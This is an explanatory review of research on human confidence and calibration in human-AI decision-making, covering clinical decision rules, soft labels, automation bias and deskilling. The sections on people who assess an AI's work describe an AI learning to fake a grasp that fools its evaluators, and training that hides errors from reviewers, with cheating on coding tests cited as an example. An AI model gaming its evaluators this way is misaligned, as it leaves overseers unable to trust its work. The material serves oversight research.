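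The size of the gap between the groups deserves little weight, because the researchers formed the groups by how many corrections stood. About 98% of all corrections stood, so the second group can have made only a small share of them. A correction also counts as right if nobody overturns it, perhaps because nobody checked it. Both authors work for the company that runs the system. The warning about behavioural scores still holds, since a score that rewards quick and settled decisions can't separate an expert from someone careless. A reviewer's experience was no better guide, as the share of corrections that stood barely changed with time on an account.

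Sinha and Pandey also trained a second model to predict whether a reviewer would confirm the AI's category. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the AI's own confidence and 0.672 for that confidence after recalibration. If the system had sent reviewers the 20% of transactions with the lowest predicted chance of confirmation, 92.5% of those would have needed correction. But without review, it would have accepted 29% of all the transactions that needed correction, compared with 36% if it had selected transactions by the AI's own confidence. An employer could use such a model to save reviewers' time if it can tolerate a fair number of errors.

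### Exaggeration, and the loss of the final say

Once people know that a formula uses their confidence, they have a reason to misreport it. In the tied example, the doctor can tip the result towards A by saying 99% instead of 90%. Halving her log-odds now gives odds of about 10 to 1, and A ends up with a 77% chance. If she does this often, her record will show that she is right about 75% of the time when she says 99%, and the system will cut her log-odds by about three-quarters. When she later gives an honest 90%, the system will treat it as 63%.

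A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport confidence only if the person cares more about her score than about the decision. A doctor who is convinced that her patient needs treatment may overstate her confidence to get it, even if that slightly lowers her score. Prizes for the best scores can also encourage misreporting. On DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images, the top 12 contestants in one experiment won between $1 and $30. Even under a proper rule, a contestant who has to overtake others may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities than by reporting honestly. Scoring many answers makes this less tempting because it reduces the role of luck.

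The doctor also no longer makes the decision. The formula uses her stated confidence but not her reasons, so it treats 90% based on a conversation with the patient the same as 90% based on an image the AI has also seen. The conversation should get more weight because it provides information the AI doesn't have. The screen could let her mark such cases, and the designer could fit a separate weight for them. The screen could also let her overrule the combined answer if she writes down why, and the clinic could later check how often she was right.

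A clinician may take less care once her judgement is only one input to a formula. The experiments with photographs and abstracts can't rule this out, because their participants answered alone and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. A clinic should therefore test the formula in real use, with the people who will supply its inputs, before trusting an accuracy figure calculated from old records.

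### Doubt in training labels

Developers can also use people's confidence to train an AI. Most training data for classification gives each item a single label, such as "blast" or "non-blast" for a white blood cell. A soft label is a probability. If an annotator is 70% sure that a cell is a blast and the developer records only "blast", training pushes the model's probability p towards 100%. With the soft label, the usual training penalty is

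−0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 70%. The model learns the doubt along with the answer.

*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) asked individual annotators for probabilities and used them as soft labels. Models trained on these labels performed about as well as models trained on single labels from roughly 8.5 times as many people. But a model trained on soft labels also learns the annotators' confidence errors. If they say 95% when 70% would be right, the model is trained to predict 95%. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) therefore calibrates each annotator's confidence before turning it into a soft label. Soft labels may be useful even without this correction. In *Learning with Confidence*, De Vries and Thierens simulated four kinds of miscalibration found in human annotators, and soft labels still beat single labels in most settings.

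Some of the reported benefit of soft labels may come from correcting wrong labels rather than from recording doubt. If the original data labels a handwritten 7 as a 1, and new annotators call it a 7 with 80% confidence, the soft label records their doubt but also fixes the mistake. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, argue that earlier studies mixed up these two effects. A fair test has to keep the most likely label the same and change only the amount of doubt recorded.

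Correcting annotators one at a time can also go wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs in which 290 people labelled images of white blood cells. Only 20% of the unlabelled cells were blasts, and people tend to miss rare things. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, which gave the annotators feedback and provided data for correcting each person's probabilities with the log-odds model. The table shows results for groups whose feedback images were also 20% blasts. Each label combines nine people's judgements, and a blast counts as missed if its label is below 50%.

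| How the researchers made the label | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| Share of yes votes | 28% |
| Average of individually corrected probabilities | about 55% |
| The same average, corrected again as a whole | about 9% |

Individual correction nearly doubled the misses because it made each annotator suitably cautious about a rare event, and averaging did nothing to reduce that caution. Suppose nine annotators each say 35% when the base rate is 20%. Each has evidence that multiplies the odds of a blast by about 2.15. If even three of them have independent evidence, the combined chance is 71%, but the average is still 35%. In the experiment, about 75% of the cells with average labels between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction fixed this problem, with false alarms on only about 3% of the other cells.

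The 50% cut-off makes the individually corrected labels look worse than they would be in a clinic that followed up every cell above 25%. But Epping and colleagues also found that these labels had the worst calibration, so the threshold wasn't the only problem. Networks trained on the different labels showed much the same pattern of errors. A designer should therefore calibrate the figure that the system will use, after combining people's judgements, because calibrating each person's judgements doesn't guarantee that the combined figure will be calibrated.

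Developers may also have to choose between a model that is calibrated and one whose confidence matches people's uncertainty. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems* reports a trade-off between the two, although recalibrated soft labels made models more accurate. If a model is right nearly every time on cells that people find difficult, its confidence can't match both its own accuracy and their uncertainty.

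### People who assess an AI's work

Developers also ask people to judge what an AI has produced. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences and the majority vote of several people about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people did better, by 71.3% to 60.5%. Using their votes only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which probably flatters the result a little.)

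Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people also saw the search results and quotations that the checker had found, without its verdict. People who saw the verdict and its reasoning as well followed the verdict too often when it was wrong. In a later round, when people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the verdict and confidence made them less accurate. So anyone who fits a formula to people's judgements has to refit it as those people change.

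Sometimes evaluators know what they want but are mistaken about what the AI did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of an AI trying to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand and judged its behavior. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball, so people approved and the AI learned to hover. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as feedback on what the evaluator thought had happened.

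In their theory, an evaluator's score is the sum of the values of the features she believes are present. Suppose she scores two videos:

| What she believes happened | What happened | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand grasped the ball | Hand hovered in front of it | 10 |
| Hand grasped the ball and knocked over a cup | The same | 6 |

If the developer knows her beliefs, the developer can infer from her scores that she values a grasp at 10, a spilled cup at −4 and hovering at 0. Ordinary training would have rewarded hovering with 10. But if the camera never shows the cup, the developer can't learn from her scores that she minds spills. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across the videos to separate every combination of features that can occur.

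Their work is purely theoretical, and the difficulty becomes finding out what the evaluator believes. They suggest approximating these beliefs with the internal representations of large AI models, which nobody can fully check. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* is less ambitious and treats some of an annotator's choices as less reliable than others during training. In a standard model, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on how much more they value A. The paper multiplies that difference by a reliability factor, which makes the modelled choice close to a coin toss when the annotator can't judge the subject, so the AI learns little from it. In the paper's test, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy. The developer still needs a way to estimate the factor.

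### Judgements without an answer key

Correcting a person's confidence requires cases with known answers, but some of the most important judgements about AI have none. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding whether a new AI is safe to release. Developers can't release a possibly dangerous system to see what it does, so they run substitute tests and judge what the results imply. That judgement should be a calibrated probability, but nobody has a hundred similar releases with known outcomes to calibrate it against.

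Combining tests gives less protection when they share errors. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous AI 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time, but if they depend on the same mistaken assumption, all three could miss it 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated among AIs doing research than among human researchers, because copies of one model share their training.

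They also argue that human approval isn't a reliable sign that AI-written research is correct. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 70 are sound, 20 contain errors that reviewers notice and 10 contain errors that they miss, so reviewers approve 80. Training on their approval removes the visible errors. If the other two kinds keep the same ratio, about 87 of the next 100 reports are sound and 13 contain hidden errors. The work has improved, but reviewers now approve all of it and no longer see any sign that something is wrong. If reports with hidden errors are easier to write than sound ones, training could increase their share further.

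The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is necessarily indirect. The paper's examples from current models, such as false proofs and cheating on coding tests, are errors that people caught. Human science contains undetected errors too, and later work usually exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that a wrong judgement about a dangerous AI might cause harm before anyone could correct it. They see two possible approaches, both unsolved. One is to train AI on tasks that people can check and predict how well this carries over to tasks they can't. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

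In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call for more study of the human judges themselves and name five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and depend on context, their values differ, they have little time and attention, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise. Correcting stated confidence addresses part of the first bottleneck and perhaps part of the last. It does nothing about differing values, because people can disagree about what matters without anyone making an error.

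Designers who lack a full answer key can plant known mistakes in the material and record how often reviewers catch them and how confident the reviewers are, much as DiagnosUs mixes in images with known answers. This tests reviewers only on mistakes that somebody knew how to plant. A reviewer who catches 95% of those may catch far fewer of the mistakes that no human would think of making.

### People as the source of information about values

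It may be wrong to treat the person as an unreliable oracle on questions of value. Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human preferences. An AI may become good at predicting what people want, but the researchers doubt it could find out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them.

What people say about their own values can be wrong, even when they are confident. A patient may be certain that she would find life on dialysis unbearable, then start treatment and discover that she values it. Her prediction was overconfident, and an AI with data on thousands of similar patients might have made a better one. But the prediction was wrong because of how she experienced dialysis, so she is still the source of the information about her values, even though she first reported it inaccurately.

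A stronger objection is that people's answers vary with the wording of the question and the arguments they have just heard, so there may be no settled value to report. A sufficiently good AI could instead predict what a group of people would conclude after careful discussion, and act on that. To check its predictions, people would have to hold at least some of those discussions and compare the results, and their values may change between comparisons. They would have a smaller role than judging every case, but their conclusions would still be the only standard for judging the AI's predictions.

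A system can correct estimates of the outcome, as with the frail patient's operation. It can also check that the patient understands what a 10% risk of death means, but it can't correct how much risk she will accept, because it has no record of right answers to compare her choice with.

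## Checking what assistance does to confidence over time

Working with an AI can change how sure people feel, so a correction based on their earlier answers can become outdated. Suppose a clinic has learned that its doctor is right 70% of the time when she says she is 90% confident, and it corrects her figures with the log-odds model. After six months of working with an AI that usually shows 80% confidence, she starts to say 80% on the same kinds of cases. She is still right 70% of the time, but the old correction now turns her 80% into 63%. If the AI disagrees with her and shows 65%, the system chooses the AI's answer, although hers is more likely to be right.

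Her accuracy without the AI may change too. Most trials would miss either change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it.

### Confidence that moves towards the AI's

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people the income-prediction task that Ma and colleagues used. Each person judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of the profiles it judged, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. In the middle stage, people gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so the AI could affect those responses only through what people had seen on earlier profiles.

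The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The table shows how much this gap shrank compared with the first stage, in standard deviations.

| Group | While working with the AI | After the AI had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No feedback on answers | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after every answer | 0.32 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

While the AI was present, feedback weakened the shift in people's confidence but did not prevent it. Once the AI had gone, the experiment couldn't distinguish a small lasting shift from none. Confidence shifted whether the AI advised people, a rule chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, or people only watched the AI decide. The experiment detected no difference between these roles.

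People's accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, so the shift in confidence changed their calibration. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same movement improved their calibration.

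When the AI advised, people with worse calibration rejected more correct advice (a correlation of 0.34), accepted less wrong advice (−0.23) and had lower final accuracy (−0.22). Ma and colleagues had found that poorly calibrated people both rejected more correct advice and accepted more wrong advice. The results may differ because most of Li and colleagues' participants were overconfident, and overconfident people resist bad advice as well as good. Poor calibration correlated more strongly with low final accuracy (−0.43) when the more confident party's answer was adopted automatically, which is the rule the clinic used in the first example.

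The main weakness of Li and colleagues' experiment is that it had no control group doing all three stages without an AI. Most participants were less sure than the AI, so if practice alone made people more confident, they would seem to be moving towards the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began surer than the AI became less sure, but regression to the mean could produce that too. A better test would give people AIs that differ only in how confident they look. The white-blood-cell experiment did roughly this, and novices who had seen the cautious figures gave less extreme probabilities after the AI was removed. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that an AI's confidence affects how confident people are. Neither shows how long the effect lasts, because each took place in a single session.

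### Better scores with the same overestimation

Chatbots give people worked answers in prose, which might affect confidence differently than a prediction and a percentage would. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 LSAT logic problems with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. A second experiment added a group without AI and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate of their score.

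| Group in the second experiment | Score out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of their own scores by about the same amount. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review, however, says that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI. The first experiment did suggest a wider gap, but its comparison figures came from an older study by other researchers.

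Confidence ratings for single answers also show no sign that AI widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. People with ChatGPT averaged about 85 on a scale from 0 (unsure) to 100 (certain) and were right 67% of the time, while people without it averaged about 75 and were right 49% of the time. If we read the scale as a percentage, the gap was 18 points with AI and about 27 without. In both groups, confidence was equally poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.62 and 0.61. The groups may not be comparable, however, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work without AI but only 5 of the 250 recruited to work with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

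On other tasks people underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points and those with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. Designers therefore can't assume that a chatbot will make users overconfident. But users can remain badly overconfident while their work improves, as the people with ChatGPT did, and a manager who looked only at their scores wouldn't notice.

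### Whether AI flattens the link between skill and self-assessment

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning–Kruger effect vanished when people used AI. They fitted a model in which

estimated share right = Φ((skill + b) / σ)

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability, b is a bias that everyone in a group shares, and σ controls how closely estimates follow skill. If σ is 1, everyone's estimate is off by the same shift. If σ is above 1, estimates bunch together, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones do. In the first experiment σ was 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it. The model then implies these estimates:

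| Real share right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 84% | 76% | 92% |

The table shows that self-assessment rose more steeply with performance when people had AI, so "flattening" is a misleading word for the result. Overestimation became more even because strong performers went from underestimating themselves to overestimating themselves, like everyone else.

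The raw scores still show the familiar pattern of low scorers overestimating themselves the most. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. Luck could explain much of this difference. If everyone had a 65% chance of solving each of the 20 problems, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the actual standard deviation was 2.9. In the second experiment, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, but their plausible ranges overlapped.

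A bigger difficulty is that "skill" here means the score a person got with ChatGPT's help, and ChatGPT averaged 13.65 on its own. Someone who copied every answer would look as skilled as someone who understood the problems. The experiments therefore can't show whether people weak at logic became better judges of their own ability. A designer who wants to know which users could catch the AI's mistakes has to test them without it. Asking users how much they know about AI won't help much, since people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments).

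### Where the extra confidence comes from

People may credit themselves with the AI's work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive an AI's plan or not. Receiving the plan raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI.

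Some of that extra confidence may be justified. In a companion experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan. Plans written with the AI's help covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But the researchers had secretly removed an important step from the AI's plan, and 15% of the plans written with its help contained that step, compared with 30% of those written without it. The confidence question was also about planning "this event", so higher answers don't show that people thought better of their abilities in general.

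The logic problems suggest that people may overrate the AI more than themselves. In the first experiment, participants' average estimate of how many problems they could solve without AI barely changed, from 11.64 before starting to 11.61 afterwards. Their estimate of how many ChatGPT could solve alone rose from 16.5 to 17.7, about four more than it actually solved.

Fluent text is another possible cause. Koch describes an experiment on 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared the effects of a conversation and a bare hint that named the same wrong answer. People who had been right and very sure switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% after a hint. The conversations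 contained arguments as well as smooth prose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

People may also feel more confident because the work was easy. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally prompt people to check. This is plausible, but the logic experiment offers little support for it. The 59% of participants who described relying heavily on ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the whole group.

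The causes call for different remedies. Showing the AI's record helps people who overrate it, and shorter explanations help people who mistake fluency for accuracy. If people put in too little effort, it makes more sense to ask them for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. The evidence doesn't yet show which cause matters most, so a designer should try one change at a time.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

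If people noticed when an AI was unreliable, their own caution would limit the damage. Jones and colleagues tested whether people do notice. University students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, they told it to argue against the student's own answer to a question the student had been very unsure about.

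| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The two columns come from separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students. A third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a harder test. This time, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which students had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. With feedback, students gave in to a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and to a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

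Students without feedback had very little evidence of the assistant's errors. They still rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but followed it just as readily. Students' trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed the errors.

The conversations also made students much surer of their own answers. In the first experiment, average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

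An assistant instructed to argue for wrong answers is an extreme case, and four conversations give users little history to judge it by. Real assistants are usually right, which gives users even less reason to become suspicious. Where doctors learn outcomes late or never, a clinic can't count on their complaints to reveal that its AI has got worse.

Frequent use is also weak evidence that an AI is helping. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, randomly assigned people to do two simple tasks with a chatbot or alone, then let everyone choose whether to use the chatbot for two easy ones. Those who had already used it chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more likely to think it saved time. In a related experiment, the chatbot made easy tasks take ten seconds longer.

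### When unaided performance falls

Calibration can also get worse because people's accuracy drops while their confidence stays the same. Such a drop in accuracy has been reported in everyday colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes an observational study at several centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% before its routine use to 22.4% afterwards.

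That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study can't establish that the AI caused it, because doctors weren't randomly assigned to use the AI. The patients examined in the later period may have been at lower risk, or the doctors may have been busier. Once a centre uses an AI routinely, the patients it examines without one may also differ from the rest. A comparison with similar centres that never adopted the AI would have helped to rule out changes that affected all centres.

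The detection rates also don't measure how confident the doctors were. The doctors had become more overconfident if they felt as sure as before that they had missed nothing, but their calibration may have been unaffected if they noticed they were finding less and became more doubtful. Greater overconfidence is easy to imagine, because a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out at the time.

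The review's other evidence is mixed. In experiments with 1,222 people, those who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer arithmetic and reading problems than people who had never had one. This may partly reflect annoyance at losing it. But customer-support agents kept some of their speed gains when their AI went down. A clinic therefore has to measure how AI assistance affects its own staff.

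### A comparison group that starts and stops at different times

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly dividing decision-makers into people who always have the AI, people who never do, people who start at different times and people who stop at different times. They designed this to measure outcomes, but a clinic could record confidence in the same way. Suppose the results after six months are as follows:

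| Group of doctors | Right answers | Average confidence in the final answer | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Received it this month | 79% | 82% | 3 points |
| Have had it for six months | 75% | 86% | 11 points |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 66% | 80% | 14 points |

The AI initially raises accuracy by nine points. With long use, accuracy falls four points from its level at first use, which is the habituation effect. Doctors who lose the AI do four points worse than those who never had it, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. A one-month trial would have shown a large gain and better calibration but missed all the later changes.

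Switching the AI on and off at random from case to case is simpler, but it can give misleading results because the same doctor judges cases with and without the AI. What she learns or forgets while using it affects her answers when it is off.

Using a comparison group also has limitations. It assumes that a doctor's decisions don't depend on whether her colleagues have the AI, which is doubtful if they discuss cases. It also assumes that the AI stays the same, so an update part-way through makes the results harder to interpret. A small clinic may have too few doctors to divide into groups. It could compare itself with a similar clinic that adopts the AI later, though the two may differ in other ways.

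### What to record in daily use

**Unaided cases.** The clinic can hide the AI's output on a random 5% of cases but still record it. This shows how accurate and confident each doctor is without help. The clinic needs about 960 of these cases in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 64%, so it will usually have to pool its doctors' cases, and could then miss one doctor whose skills are fading. Doctors may also try harder when they see that the output is hidden. If hiding it would put patients at risk, the doctor can answer first and see the AI's output before she acts, but she may take less care over an answer she expects the AI to check.

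**Right and wrong overrides.** Suppose that in every 1,000 cases a doctor used to overrule the AI 100 times and was right 50 times. A year later she overrules it 60 times and is right 15 times. She catches 70% fewer of the AI's errors, while her wrong overrides have only fallen from 50 to 45. A clinic that looked only at the total could mistake this for healthy growing trust. The clinic also has to check how many errors the AI made, because a better AI leaves fewer to catch. It can then compare the share of the AI's wrong answers that she overrules with the share of its right answers that she overrules. To find mistakes that she and the AI share, the clinic has to check outcomes on cases where they agreed.

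If a doctor's confidence before advice rises towards the AI's average but her unaided accuracy doesn't improve, she may be adopting the AI's confidence. If advice raises her confidence equally on answers that turn out right and wrong, it isn't helping her tell the two apart. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points in their first answers and by only 3.0 in their final answers. A clinic that recorded only final confidence would mostly be measuring the AI's influence. Even confidence recorded before advice reflects earlier contact with the AI, so the clinic needs a baseline from before deployment. Doctors who have to enter a number hundreds of times may also start doing it out of habit, and the clinic can't tell from the log when this has happened.

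### When to change the design

The clinic should decide in advance which results will lead to a change, because it is easy to explain away a bad quarter afterwards.

| What the records show | What to change |
|---|---|
| Confidence before advice rises but unaided accuracy doesn't | Recalculate the correction and show doctors their own calibration |
| Unaided accuracy falls relative to the comparison group | Give doctors more cases without the AI, with prompt feedback |
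| Doctors accept more of the AI's wrong answers | Report outcomes sooner, and test the display without explanations |
| Doctors reject more of the AI's right answers | Ask them to estimate their own accuracy and the AI's, to see which they misjudge |
| The developer updates the AI | Collect a new baseline and check the old corrections against it |

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If a clinic tests five measures every quarter and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the clinic has a 64% chance of at least one in a year, assuming the tests are independent. Waiting for the same warning in two consecutive quarters cuts this to about 4%, but delays the response by three months. The clinic should compare each quarter with the original baseline as well as with the previous quarter. A doctor whose overconfidence grows by two points a quarter might never trigger an alarm based on quarterly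 change, but after two years she would be 16 points more overconfident than at the start.

Thresholds based on averages will miss rare and serious failures. If the AI overlooks one uncommon type of cancer and doctors follow it every time, accuracy across all cases will barely fall. A serious injury or a missed cancer should therefore prompt an immediate review, regardless of the quarterly figures.
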